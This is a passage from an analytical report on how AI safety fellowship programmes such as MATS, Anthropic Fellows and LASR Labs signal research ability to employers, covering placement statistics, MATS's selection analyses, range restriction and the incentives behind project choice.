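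This is a sensible way to run a short programme, because a newcomer left alone could easily spend two of the four months on a question an expert would have rejected in an afternoon. But the arrangement makes the finished paper hard to interpret.

Suppose two fellows with the same mentor each publish a first-author paper. One received a detailed plan and carried it out well. The other received a vague idea, found that the obvious experiment couldn't test it, and designed a better one. The papers might look equally good, and an employer who wants someone to run experiments within an existing agenda might be happy with either fellow. An employer with no senior researcher to spare needs the second fellow, but can't tell from the papers which one that is.

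Author order helps a little in judging who did the work. In machine learning, the first author has normally done most of it, and a senior supervisor often comes last. But when Anthropic announced its pilot round, it aimed for every fellow to produce a paper as first or joint first author. If a programme achieves that, first authorship no longer distinguishes its fellows from one another. Anthropic's list of past projects credits the study of owl-loving models to two named fellows "et al.", with mentors including Samuel Marks and Owain Evans. An outsider can't tell from that who thought of using lists of numbers. A paper's contribution statement can clarify some of this, but even a careful one seldom records how much help each person needed.

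High publication rates weaken the evidence further. Take 200 fellows, with invented numbers, and suppose that 60 of them are strong. If 95% of the strong fellows and 75% of the others finish a paper, 57 strong fellows and 105 others will have one. An employer who already knows that an applicant was a fellow would put the chance that they are strong at 30%. Learning about the paper raises it only to 35%. Learning that there is no paper lowers it to 8%, because just 3 of the 38 fellows without one are strong. In a programme where most people publish, then, the employer learns more from a missing paper than from a finished one. (The missing paper may still have an innocent explanation, such as a result that the company wanted to keep private.)

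Work done after the main programme is better evidence of independence. MATS lets fellows apply for an extension of several months, during which they see their mentors less often. Fellows in the April to July 2024 extension told MATS that the main programme had introduced them to the field, while the extension gave them time to finish experiments and write papers. MATS admitted 36 of 50 applicants, based on a mentor's endorsement, independent funding, and a research plan that alumni and contractors had assessed. A paper from this period still isn't entirely the fellow's own work, because MATS's research managers helped with priorities, deadlines and writing.

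Getting into an extension is less impressive than doing good work in one. About 80% of the fellows who applied for one in recent MATS cohorts got in, as did about 90% in Pivotal's last round.

### What the mentor saw

A mentor knows much of what the paper leaves out, such as who proposed the key experiment and what the fellow did when a promising result disappeared. This is one reason hiring managers prefer a trusted colleague's assessment to a list of publications.

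Mentors vary in how well they know their fellows. Pivotal's fellows meet their mentor once a week for nine weeks, so the mentor may have had only about nine conversations with each fellow. A research manager also sees each fellow weekly and may know as much about how they work. Early MATS alumni said that the less useful mentors generally had very little time or little mentoring experience, and such mentors would presumably also have less to tell an employer.

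References are also hard to compare. One mentor may call a fellow excellent for work that another would call solid, and both have some interest in seeing their fellows succeed. After interviewing employers in late 2025, MATS recommended that training programmes standardise mentor evaluations, which would help employers who don't know the mentor.

When a fellow's mentor works for the employer, the employer has little need to guess from a paper who did what, because the programme serves as a trial period lasting months. Anthropic doesn't promise its fellows jobs, but says that strong performance during the programme may indicate a good fit. Constellation's Astra Fellowship tells applicants that many fellows are likely to join organisations taking part in the programme. One earlier fellow, Aryan Bhatt, worked with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, then took a job at Redwood and now runs a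 team there. LASR Labs reports that many of its alumni have continued working with their supervisors.

### Where fellows end up

Most published figures on outcomes come from the programmes themselves, often in calls for applications. Anthropic gave results for its first cohort in an earlier version of *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*. It had already announced them on X on 11 December 2025, according to Blockchain News' *Anthropic expands AI fellowship*. MATS, which has been more open than most, surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024 and followed up the spring 2024 extension separately.

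| Programme | People covered | Public output | Work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows, first cohort (reported December 2025) | Planned as 10 to 15 | Over 80% produced papers | Over 40% joined Anthropic |
| Anthropic Fellows, all cohorts (autumn 2026) | More than 200 took part | Over 65% published | Over 35% of past cohorts joined Anthropic |
| MATS, programmes from 2021 to 2023 (surveyed 2024) | 72 respondents | 68% published alignment research | 49% working or interning in alignment, 29% researching independently |
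| MATS, spring 2024 extension (followed up to December 2024) | 36 fellows, 18 of whom gave career details | 75% published in some form | 61% full-time on AI safety, 6% at technical safety organisations |
| Astra, first cohort | Not given | Not given | Over 80% in full-time AI safety jobs |
| LASR Labs, previous cohorts (2026) | Not given | Every team writes a paper | 90% went on to work in AI safety or security |

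None of these rates measures a programme's effect, because programmes choose people with good prospects, some of whom would have found the same jobs anyway.

If Anthropic's first cohort was the planned size, "over 40%" means about five to seven people, and one fellow's decision would have changed the rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. The company's wording has varied. In its job advertisement for the 2026 cohorts, it says over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts received a full-time offer, which is not the same as accepting one. Rumage (2026), in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, puts the share with offers at 25% to 50%.

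The later figures cover many more people and are lower, though not necessarily because the fellows got worse. Anthropic shortened the programme from six months to four, and the newest of the 200 fellows may not have had time to publish. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 200 are from past cohorts. If 150 are, more than 50 have joined the company, which exceeds the 40 technical safety staff it had in total according to the 2025 field estimate. Either that estimate was too low or the fellowship has become one of Anthropic's main ways of hiring safety researchers.

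The best-known figure for MATS comes from a fundraising post, in which Kidd wrote that 80% of alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety. He also gave a total of 446 alumni, but that includes people from 2025, so the 80% covers a smaller group whose size he did not give. The 2024 survey found a similar share, 78%, but well over a third of those people were researching independently. They may have been doing excellent work, often on grants, but no employer had hired them to do it.

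Only 46% of the about 157 alumni MATS contacted in 2024 responded, so the true share working in alignment could differ a good deal from 78%. It would be 36% if none of the non-respondents worked in alignment and 90% if all of them did, though neither extreme is likely. People who have left a field are probably less inclined to answer a survey about it, which would put the true figure somewhat below 78%.

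The spring 2024 extension shows the sharpest contrast between publishing and finding a job. Three quarters of the fellows published a paper, a forum post or code, but about five months after the extension ended, only one of the 18 fellows who reported on their careers (6%) was at a technical safety organisation. Six were doing independent research, four were pursuing doctorates and three had no job. Elsewhere in its report, MATS says that about 17% found work at established organisations, which would be three people. That figure may include employers outside safety. MATS is also inconsistent about peer review, giving 57% in one place as the share of all fellows with a peer-reviewed paper and in another as the share of published work that a conference accepted.

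Most of the fellows had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned to and succeeded. One person joined such a company, but not to work on safety. These fellows may have had an unusually hard time finding work, because anyone who had a job by the end of the main programme had less reason to apply for the extension. Five months is also a short time to find a research post.

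Other programmes publish less data on outcomes. LASR Labs reports that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted half of the papers from its spring 2025 cohort, but doesn't say how many papers the cohort wrote. Pivotal names employers that its 129 alumni have joined but gives no placement rate. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names selected alumni from among more than 200 fellows. SPAR says that its participants have published at major conferences and found jobs, but it gives no rates either. It tells applicants that their project will be a strong signal for future opportunities.

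The broadest outside check is *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, for which Clay went through 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships. About 80% of the people seemed to be working in AI safety, close to MATS's own figure. Clay extracted the data with AI tools, judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety, and called the result directional. The sample leaves out anyone who never listed the fellowship on LinkedIn and includes some people who were still fellows.

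Clay also found that 11.1% of the sample did another fellowship afterwards, with rates of 20.2% among ERA fellows and 6.9% among MATS fellows. These people either did not get a permanent job straight after one completed project or chose not to take one. One reader found this unsurprising because some people need six months of funding and mentorship to change careers, while others need three.

### Which part do employers respond to?

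In the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked its alumni how the programme had helped them, and it analysed 106 of the 123 responses. It counted 32 mentions of better research or technical skills, 30 of a stronger résumé, 24 of professional connections, 21 of a reference from the mentor and 13 of individual support from MATS staff. Skills were the most common single answer, but MATS wrote in its summary that alumni named them less often than connections and credentials. That is true only if the other categories are added together, and some people chose more than one category.

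In the 2024 survey, too, alumni who described their progress through hiring rounds credited skills (49%) more often than legible career capital (38%), meaning achievements an employer can easily recognise. Skill is less visible than a paper on a CV, but it shows in a coding test or technical interview. A fellowship may therefore help someone get a job even if the employer pays little attention to the programme's name or the paper.

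These answers can't separate the effect of a publication on employers from that of the MATS name, because a stronger résumé could mean either or both. Alumni also know more about what they learned than about why an employer chose them, and those who were pleased with the programme were probably more likely to respond.

It would be more informative to know whether fellows received job offers before or after their papers appeared. If the offer came first, the published paper can't have persuaded the employer, and the more likely reason is the fellow's admission to the programme, the mentor's opinion or the fellow's performance in interviews. The research itself could still have mattered, because an employer that hosted the fellow may have read a draft. No programme has published the dates of offers alongside the dates of papers.

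Many fellows finish with nothing published, according to the 2025 survey. Of the 15 respondents whose latest cohort was summer 2025, 6 reported a publication since joining MATS. Of the 12 whose latest cohort was the extension after the summer 2024 programme, 10 did. The groups are small and the extension gave people more time to write, but a fellow who applied for jobs right after summer 2025 would probably have had no paper to show.

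Some fellows do find jobs that quickly. Michael Chen worked with METR during Astra and joined its policy team immediately afterwards. He says taking part led directly to the job. METR had seen his work, so it had little need to wait for a publication. Anthropic's first cohort fits the same explanation. About half or more of the fellows who produced papers did not join the company, so a paper alone cannot have secured a job there, although some may have preferred to go elsewhere.

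Papers seem likely to matter more to employers that had no part in the fellowship. One respondent to MATS's 2024 survey said that the skills they built and a workshop paper they produced led directly to a job in alignment. LASR Labs promises applicants a published result as evidence that they can do research. A fellow who applies to an organisation where nobody knows the mentor may have little besides a paper to show at the first screening. If the paper is still months away, a detailed reference and a readable draft can at least show that employer which parts of the project the fellow did.

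## How well does past output predict later research performance?

Employers who hire on research output assume that people who have done good work will keep doing it. The fullest test of that assumption in AI safety is a selection analysis dated 10 May 2026, which MATS (2026) apparently produced to plan its autumn admissions. It compares fellows' applications with their mentors' later ratings and with whether the fellows went on to publish.

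The analysis is public but unsigned, and it has not been peer reviewed. It is probably MATS's own work, because it draws on application records and mentor evaluations that an outsider would be unlikely to have. MATS's official admissions page describes a similar process but doesn't mention the analysis. The method notes refer to an instruction file for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so an AI system may have done part of the work. The numbers of fellows behind the mentor-rating results also conflict. One page gives 57, 67 and 55 for three cohorts, while *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* gives 37, 58 and 55. The results are worth knowing because no other programme seems to have published anything comparable, but they are closer to working notes than to a finished study.

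### Predicting mentors' ratings

Mentors rated fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* averaged the four ratings into one score and fitted a statistical model to predict it from the fellow's application. The usual measure of success is R², the share of the variance in the scores that the model explains. A model that explains 0% does no better than guessing the average for everyone, and one that explains 100% predicts every score exactly.

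The results cover cohorts 7 to 9, because mentors had not yet rated the fellows in the latest cohort, cohort 10 (summer 2026). So nobody has tested the scoring formula that MATS introduced in 2026 against mentors' ratings. For cohort 7, the model used a coding score, the applicant's level of education, and counts of background items at three levels (familiar, applied and expert). For cohorts 8 and 9, it also used reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation.

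| Cohort | Fellows | Variance in ratings explained | What meaningless features would explain, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 8% | about 9% |
| 8 | 67 | 34% | about 14% |
| 9 | 55 | 26% | about 17% |

The last column matters because a model with many features and few people will always find some accidental patterns. If the features were random numbers, the model would on average explain a share equal to the number of features divided by one less than the number of fellows. For cohort 7 that is 5/56, or about 9%. (This treats the three counts as separate features, which makes five features for cohort 7 and nine for the others.)

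The cohort 7 model did no better than chance, though it had no score for publications. The cohort 8 model did clearly better. The cohort 9 result was only modestly above chance, and with 55 fellows, some of the difference could be luck.

MATS summarizes the variance explained as "at most ~25%", which is wrong for cohort 8 according to its own figures. The standard correction for the number of features would reduce 34% to about 23%, and 26% to about 12%, so the summary may be about right, but nothing indicates that MATS made this correction.

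The summary also calls the publication record the most consistent signal across cohorts and recommends that reviewers keep scoring it. But according to the detailed results on ratings, no feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts, and research independence, not publications, looked meaningful in cohorts 8 and 9. The summary and the detailed results can both be right if publications had a weak effect in the same direction each time. However, reviewers scored publications in only two of the three cohorts, so the claim of consistency is based on two results.

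Employers short of supervisors say they want something close to research independence. Reviewers presumably judge independence partly from past projects, so an applicant's output could matter even if the number of papers doesn't. According to MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, the four reviewers' scores alone explained 18% of the variance in ratings in cohort 9. Fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation averaged 7.65 out of 10, against 7.31 for the others, but information about the referee did not improve the model's predictions once it included the reviewers' scores.

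### Predicting later papers

Publishing is a yes-or-no outcome, so MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen fellow who later published than to a randomly chosen fellow who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and an AUC of 1 means that the model ranked every such pair correctly.

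The AUC was 0.72 for cohort 6, 0.76 for cohort 7, 0.78 for cohort 8 and 0.75 for cohort 9. In cohorts 8 and 9, the reviewers' score for publication record contributed more to the prediction than any other feature. This is the best direct evidence in AI safety that past output predicts anything, though it is weaker than it appears from these figures.

MATS tested each model on the same fellows it had used to build the model, which inflates the measured accuracy. The cohort 8 model covers 21 fellows, of whom 10 published. That gives 110 possible pairs of one fellow who published and one who didn't, and the model ranked about 85 of them correctly. With so few fellows, it could have done this well by fitting chance patterns, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of pairs ranked correctly runs from 0.56 to 0.97.

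Those 21 fellows are also unrepresentative of their cohort. MATS listed each fellow under the latest phase they attended, so another 75 people appear under "8.1", apparently the extension that followed the main programme. Of those 75, 63% had published, compared with 48% of the 21. The test for cohort 8 therefore leaves out most of the fellows, including many of those most likely to publish.

The cohort 9 model covers 87 fellows, but only 13 had published. MATS says the fellows had about six months to do so. Some of the 13 papers may have come from projects that were nearly finished when the fellows applied. In those cases, a fellow's earlier publication record would be predicting the completion of existing work.

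An AUC of 0.75 or 0.78 also measures how well the whole model predicts, so an employer shouldn't read it as the predictive power of a list of papers. The models for cohorts 6 and 7 had no score for publications and predicted about as well. This doesn't prove that the publication record adds nothing, because the cohorts differ in other ways, including how long the fellows had had to publish.

### Are papers and ratings good measures of research?

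An employer could reliably forecast who will publish and still not know whose research is worth paying for. Some people publish more because they write up everything they do, work in subfields where an experiment takes a week, or have a friend who invites them onto papers. These factors add papers both before and after a fellowship, so earlier output would predict later output even if none of the research was useful.

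The MATS models also use a crude outcome, which is whether a fellow has at least one publication on record. A minor paper therefore counts as much as a major one, and a fellow who spent the programme building a test that an AI company now uses privately would count as a failure.

Mentors' ratings avoid some of this because the mentor saw the work. But MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports that a single underlying scale accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four ratings, depending on the cohort. MATS interprets this as a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every rating, but the best fellows may actually be better at everything. The correlations can't show which explanation is right. Either way, it is hard to use the ratings to separate research skill from, for example, enthusiasm for the mission.

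The ratings also vary little. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports average scores of 7.2 to 7.5 for cohorts 6 to 9, with the middle half of each cohort in a band of less than two points. Having a generous mentor instead of a strict one could easily move a fellow from the bottom of that band to the top.

Differences in mentors' standards limit how well any application could predict ratings. If, for illustration, they accounted for 40% of the variance, even perfect knowledge of the fellows would explain only the other 60%, and the 34% explained for cohort 8 would be more than half of what anyone could predict. MATS attributes much of the unexplained variance to factors that arise after the application, such as the project and the fit with the mentor, but noisy ratings would also leave variance unexplained, and the data can't distinguish between the two.

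A bias in the opposite direction is also possible. Mentors chose these fellows, often after looking at their past work, and may have been inclined to think they had chosen well. That would make publications look like a better predictor of performance than they are.

A third measure, reviewers' scores for the research plans fellows wrote during the programme, barely agrees with the other two. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that these scores correlated with mentors' ratings at 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in cohorts 7, 8 and 9. Their correlations with later publication were all close to zero. The plans may show a different kind of ability, or the scores may be mostly noise. If the measures of how well fellows did disagree this much, no feature of an application could predict all of them.

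### Range restriction

All of these results come from people MATS admitted, about 6% of applicants in the most recent cohort. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. This selection matters because a correlation usually weakens when measured only among people already selected on the predictor, an effect called range restriction.

Suppose past output and later performance have a correlation of 0.5 among all applicants, and a programme admits the 5% with the best output. If both are scaled so that the average applicant scores 0 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1, an applicant's later performance is half their output score plus the effect of everything else, such as health, luck and the choice of project. That effect has a variance of 0.75.

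Among the admitted 5%, everyone's output is excellent, and the standard deviation of output falls from 1 to about 0.37 (if the scores follow a bell curve). The effect of everything else varies as much as before. The correlation among the admitted is therefore:

0.5 × 0.37 / √(0.5² × 0.37² + 0.75) ≈ 0.21

Output explains 25% of the variance in performance among applicants but only about 4% among fellows. The selection still worked very well. Fellows perform on average about one standard deviation above the typical applicant, and nearly four in ten are in the top tenth of all applicants, compared with the one in ten expected from random selection.

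Even the correlation of 0.21 would be hard to detect in a programme with 60 fellows. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.44, which includes zero, so an analyst might well report that output did not predict later performance.

Real programmes select on several qualities at once, which can make each look even less predictive among those admitted. Suppose reasoning ability is unrelated to output but predicts performance equally well, and the programme admits the top 5% on the sum of the two. The correlation between output and performance among fellows then falls to about 0.12, because fellows with few papers needed exceptional reasoning ability to get in, and so perform about as well as those with many.

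Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, found the same problem in computer simulations of university admissions. The correlations a university observes among its students depend as much on how it chose them as on what causes success among applicants. *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?* (2019) cites a real example, a psychology programme that ignored scores on the GRE, a standardised test for graduate applicants, when it admitted students. The scores predicted performance in research-related classes with a validity of 0.55 to 0.70, but the validity was much lower in a subset with a narrower range of scores.

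MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* shows a similar fall. It tests how well the overall application score for summer 2026 predicted which applicants mentors would rank. The AUC was 0.82 among all 1,683 applicants to the empirical track and 0.68 among the 791 who reached the mentors. The first figure is partly circular, because MATS used the score to decide who reached the mentors, and mentors could rank only those applicants. The second is a fairer test of how well the score predicted mentors' choices, but it doesn't measure how the people they chose performed.

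MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that the composite score had almost no correlation with results on a separately designed take-home test. However, all 87 people who took the test had already passed several rounds of selection.

The weak results among fellows don't settle whether research output is useful for a first screening, because they could occur whether or not output predicts performance among all applicants. To cut hundreds of applications to a shortlist, an employer needs the correlation among all applicants, which nobody has measured. The weaker correlation among fellows is the right one for choosing between two finalists with good publications.

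MATS similarly thinks that applications can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and that fine ranking within the top fifth is "largely guesswork". It makes a stronger claim on its public page for autumn 2026, where it tells applicants that standardised assessments for certain tracks test "the skills most predictive of success".

### Studies from other sciences

Academic research has much larger samples and longer careers to examine. *Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, 2025) used data on 4,659 alumni of 80 programmes in the United States that train doctors to do research. It found that college grades, admission test scores and the number of years between college and the programme did not predict how long people took to graduate, whether they ended up in a workplace that does research, or how much of their time they spent on research. This was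 true of these measures alone and together with the applicant's age, sex and background.

The gap between college and the programme is most relevant to AI safety, because nearly everyone who takes one now spends it doing research. In the data, taking a gap predicted neither whether a student would finish nor whether they would have a career in research, although more than 70% of programme directors in an earlier survey thought it definitely or probably predicted finishing. Brass and colleagues suspect that applicants take gap years partly because they think admissions committees want them to.

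Like MATS's, this study includes only people who had been admitted, a weakness Brass and colleagues acknowledge. The alumni's grades varied widely, from 2.09 to 4.00 on a four-point scale, and comparing only the top and bottom fifths didn't make grades more predictive. But a committee that admits someone with poor grades has usually seen something else it likes, which would hide the value of grades, as in the example with two qualities.

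For 255 graduates of two programmes, Brass and colleagues could not predict who would work in a research setting, even after they added papers from the doctorate to their model. They did not test papers published before admission. Working in a research setting is also a career choice, and someone with five excellent papers may leave for private practice because it pays better.

Munkácsy, Herman and Győrffy (2022) tested more directly whether early output predicts later output, in *Comparison of scientometric achievements at PhD and scientific output ten years later*. For 4,790 Hungarian researchers, they counted the papers each had published in leading journals as first, last or corresponding author in the five years up to the doctorate. They then counted papers from five to ten years after it. The two periods didn't overlap, so an early paper couldn't be counted twice.

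Early output predicted later output in all eleven fields, but the strength of the correlation varied widely. It was 0.54 in mathematics, 0.44 in engineering, 0.39 in physics, 0.27 in biology and 0.23 in medicine. Squaring these figures suggests that early output explains roughly 29% of the variation in later output in mathematics and 5% in medicine. AI research had no separate category, but it is probably closer to mathematics and engineering than to medicine.

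These correlations are large enough to be useful in a first screening but far too small for choosing between two people. Most of the people studied had also stayed in research, because Munkácsy and colleagues sampled national academy members, grant applicants and people with university posts. Doctoral graduates who left science are largely missing, and their early records might have looked much the same as those of graduates who stayed.

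Early papers may also predict later ones partly because employers reward them. A new graduate with three good papers gets a post in a better laboratory, with better students and equipment, and publishes more as a result. An AI safety organisation would then be right to expect more papers from the person with the better start, but it would be misled if it used publication records to judge who was more able.

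*Can the Journal Impact Factor Be Used as a Criterion* (2017) reports that a smaller study by Laurance and colleagues, of nearly 200 biologists and environmental scientists, also found that early publication success was closely related to later success. Both this study and the Hungarian one again used early publications to predict later ones. They cover about a decade instead of six months, so the later papers are less likely to be left over from old projects, but they can't show that the research was valuable.

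A person's role on their papers matters. *Prediction of junior faculty success in biomedical research* reports that a junior academic's total number of papers did little to separate those who later succeeded from those who didn't. Having two or more first-author papers in high-impact journals was strongly associated with success. Being a middle author on such papers was not, and the successful group had slightly fewer middle-author papers in those journals. *Achieving competitive advantage in academia through early career coauthorship with top scientists* (2019) links later success to a young researcher's coauthors, which suggests that an early record's predictive value comes partly from the collaborators. This applies to a fellow whose only paper has a famous mentor as last author.

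*Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications* (Hall, O'Connell and Cook, 2017) is the study closest to what hiring managers told MATS. It followed 280 doctoral students at the University of North Carolina and counted their first-author papers. Test scores, grades, interviewers' ratings and months of previous research experience did not predict that count, but the ratings that came with letters of recommendation, typically from people who had supervised the student's research, did predict it. On a scale where 1 is exceptional and 5 is below average, students who later published at least three first-author papers had averaged 1.60, compared with 1.93 for those who published only as co-authors.

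Students who published nothing had averaged 1.82, and the difference between them and the most productive group was too small to rule out chance. The recommenders' ratings did have some predictive value among admitted students, even though range restriction should have weakened it. That supports employers who trust a former supervisor's opinion over a CV. The result is weaker evidence against research output as a credential than it first appears, because Hall and colleagues measured time spent in research, not what it produced. A student who spent twenty months in a laboratory and produced nothing counted the same as one who finished two papers in that time.

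## Do projects chosen to impress employers differ from projects chosen for learning or impact?

Hiring based on research output gives applicants a reason to choose their next project for how it will look to employers. That project may not be the one that would teach them the most or be most useful to other researchers.

No published study seems to have compared the projects that self-funded newcomers without mentors choose in order to get AI safety research jobs with the projects they choose for other reasons. The evidence consists of advice from people who have hired or mentored newcomers, a few personal accounts, and an economic model of how people behave when an employer can see only part of their work.

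### What makes a project look good

Five things in particular raise a project's value on an application: being finished by the time the engineer applies, being clearly the engineer's own work, belonging to an agenda the employer recognises, having a positive result, and being close to the employer's work.

Finishing usually helps other researchers too, because they can't use work that nobody has written up. Neel Nanda, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, argues in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025) that research generally won't matter if nobody reads it. His guide covers the branch of interpretability that looks for the mechanisms inside a model. It is less clear that finishing helps the engineer learn. Once newcomers move on to serious projects, Nanda advises them to work in sprints of one or two weeks and to drop the project after each one unless it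 looks truly promising. An engineer who must have something to show by the end of the third month can't keep doing that for long.

Employers care who did which part of a project, but this hardly matters to people who use the result. Working alone is the simplest way to get clear individual credit, but it can slow learning. When Nanda began supervising, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly conversation made. Fixing shared software avoids some of this trade-off. BlueDot's *SWE AI safety project guide*, written for software engineers, suggests fixing two to five beginner-level problems in a tool that safety researchers use. The tool's public history shows who made each fix, and the fixes benefit every user.

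A well-known research agenda comes with tutorials, working code and people to ask, so it is often a good place to learn. Its value to the field is more doubtful, because many people are already working on it. Nanda's example is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler components in the hope that people can interpret each one. He describes small refinements of the technique as a fad that is ending, and includes papers he was involved in. He often sees newcomers working on topics the field has left behind, because they are still catching up on the literature and can't tell which topics those are. A topic that an engineer picks because it is well known may therefore no longer impress experts in it.

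A positive result is easier to describe in one line of a CV than a negative one. But someone who needs a positive result is tempted to find one even if it isn't there, which Nanda calls a common mistake. He often thinks well of people who publish nuanced negative results, and poorly of those who pretend their results are better than they are, but a recruiter may not notice the difference at a first screening. For learning, it matters little whether the result is positive or negative. *So you want to work on technical AI safety* (2024), a guide by a research lead at Timaeus, counts a failed experiment as progress if the researcher learned something from it.

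*So you want to work on technical AI safety* also recommends choosing small open problems that match a particular employer's interests, then writing to the employer about the results. Its author thinks an impressive applicant might even prompt the employer to create a job. Such projects are good for learning the skills the job needs, and they can be good for impact, since at least one group has a use for the answer. But if the project is an obvious next step in the employer's work, the employer would probably have done it anyway, and the applicant has only brought the result forward by a few months.

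Of the five, then, finishing does most to serve the engineer's other aims. Clear credit and a positive result do least.

### The multitask model

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers whose employers can measure only some of their tasks, or only some aspects of a single task. They begin with a controversy over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics thought a fixed salary would be better because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication, which the tests did not measure.

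Either side could be right, depending on how the tasks interact. If they compete for the same hours, a larger reward for test results draws effort away from everything else. If they support each other, so that a teacher who works on basic skills finds it easier to teach higher-level thinking as well, the reward increases both. For a worker with one task that the employer can measure and one that it can't, Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best reward per unit of measured performance:

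reward = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r × σ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same value for the unmeasured task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much work on one task adds to the burden of the other. r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the amount of random error in the measurement. The denominator makes the reward smaller when the measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes risk.

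C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work the worker gives up for each extra hour of measured work, so the top line is the value of that extra hour minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces.

As an invented example, suppose that measurement is perfect, so the denominator is 1, and that an hour of measured work is worth 1 to the employer and an hour of unmeasured work is worth 2. If each extra hour of measured work displaces 15 minutes of unmeasured work, the best reward is 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. If it displaces 30 minutes, the best reward is zero. If the tasks support each other, so that the extra hour leads the worker to do 15 more minutes of unmeasured work, the best reward is 1.5.

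Holmstrom and Milgrom use a similar argument to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time. The homeowner can measure the completion date but not the builder's care. If a careless job would be worthless, and speed and care draw on the same limited attention, any bonus for speed leads the builder to put all of that attention into speed. A fixed fee works better because the builder will do some work without a bonus and doesn't mind how to split it between speed and care.

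The engineer's measured work is whatever an employer can see in a few minutes, such as a finished paper with a clear result. The unmeasured work includes deciding whether the question was worth asking and testing an alternative explanation that might undermine the result. The two compete for time if the engineer spends the last week polishing figures instead of running one more check. But Nanda finds that people often notice a missing experiment or an important limitation only when they start writing, so employers who reward clear write-ups may also get better research.

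The model fits the engineer's situation only loosely. In the model, a single employer benefits from both tasks and considers both when setting the reward. The reward for the engineer's project comes from many employers separately deciding whom to interview. Most of them gain little from useful research by an applicant they reject, so they have little reason to weaken the reward for finished papers, even if doing so would lead applicants to choose better projects. But the model also allows for teachers who teach higher-level thinking without extra pay, and an engineer who cares about AI safety may similarly put effort into work that no employer will see.

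### Three ways to spend three months

Suppose the engineer can extend a known method to a new case, replicate a known result, or work on an ill-defined question that nobody has turned into an experiment. All the numbers below are invented. The credential points and the field points measure different things, so they can't simply be added.

| Project | Chance of finishing | Credential value if finished | Field value if finished | Expected credential value | Expected field value |
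|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend a known method | 0.8 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Replicate a known result | 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Attack an ill-defined question | 0.2 | 15 | 40 | 3 | 8 |

Each expected value is the chance of finishing multiplied by the value if finished. An engineer who wants a job should extend the known method, and one who wants to help the field should work on the ill-defined question. A finished answer to the ill-defined question would impress employers more than any other result in the table, but the engineer who wants a job avoids it because there is a four in five chance of having nothing to show after three months.

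Most applicants care about both. With these numbers, the ill-defined question is the best choice for an engineer who values a field point at more than about 0.8 credential points, and the extension is best for everyone else. Replication is not the best choice at any weighting.

Employers could change the engineer's choice by giving credit for a good attempt. If they give 6 points for a well-argued account of an unfinished project, the expected credential value of the ill-defined question rises to 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.8, just below the extension's 8. The engineer could then work on the harder question with little harm to their job prospects.

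That calculation is generous because it assumes that every failed attempt leads to a well-argued account. If only half do, the figure falls to 5.4. Employers might also give 6 points for an unfinished extension, which would raise its expected value to 9.2, although they can usually learn less from how someone failed at a routine task. Employers also have to read an unfinished project closely to tell a sound argument from an excuse. A researcher like Nanda might do so and award the 6 points, but the same account might earn almost nothing at the first screening.

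The numbers also hold only if the engineer can recognise an ill-defined question worth 40 points. Nanda warns that novices often become confident in a research direction well before they learn to recognise the bad ones. If the engineer's real chance of success is 5%, the expected field value falls from 8 to 2, and the replication becomes the most useful of the three. *So you want to work on technical AI safety* makes a related argument about jobs. Its author once spent a lot of time trying to identify the most impactful work, and now thinks that newcomers should pick something that looks sensible and suits them. A beginner may give up very little impact by choosing the safer project, though someone with five years of research experience could give up much more.

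### What the engineer learns, even if the project fails

A failed project produces no paper and usually little of value to the field, but the engineer keeps whatever they learned from it. The value of learning therefore needs to be calculated separately, without multiplying it by the chance of finishing. In the example, the replication is 4.4 expected credential points behind the extension, but it is still the better choice for an engineer who would learn enough extra from it to make up the difference.

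Beginners probably learn more from replicating a paper than from running an original experiment. When they replicate a paper, they can compare their result with the published one, so a mistake in the code is likely to show up. In an original experiment, a strange result could be a discovery or a bug, and someone without a mentor may take weeks to find out which.

The researcher Richard Ngo wrote the section on replication in *Advice on pursuing technical AI safety research*, which dates from the time of GPT-3, an early large language model. He advises readers to pick the paper that will teach them the most and to start very simply, because a project that takes too little time is better than one that gets stuck halfway. He recommends that newcomers to machine learning begin with something like image classification and leave alignment papers for later. After matching the original result, they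 can try the method on new data or make small improvements.

Building an image classifier might teach an engineer a great deal in two weeks, but a safety employer would hardly notice it on a CV. *Advice for entering AI safety research* similarly says that a project can provide valuable experience without involving AI safety, and that newcomers should probably work on other people's ideas at first.

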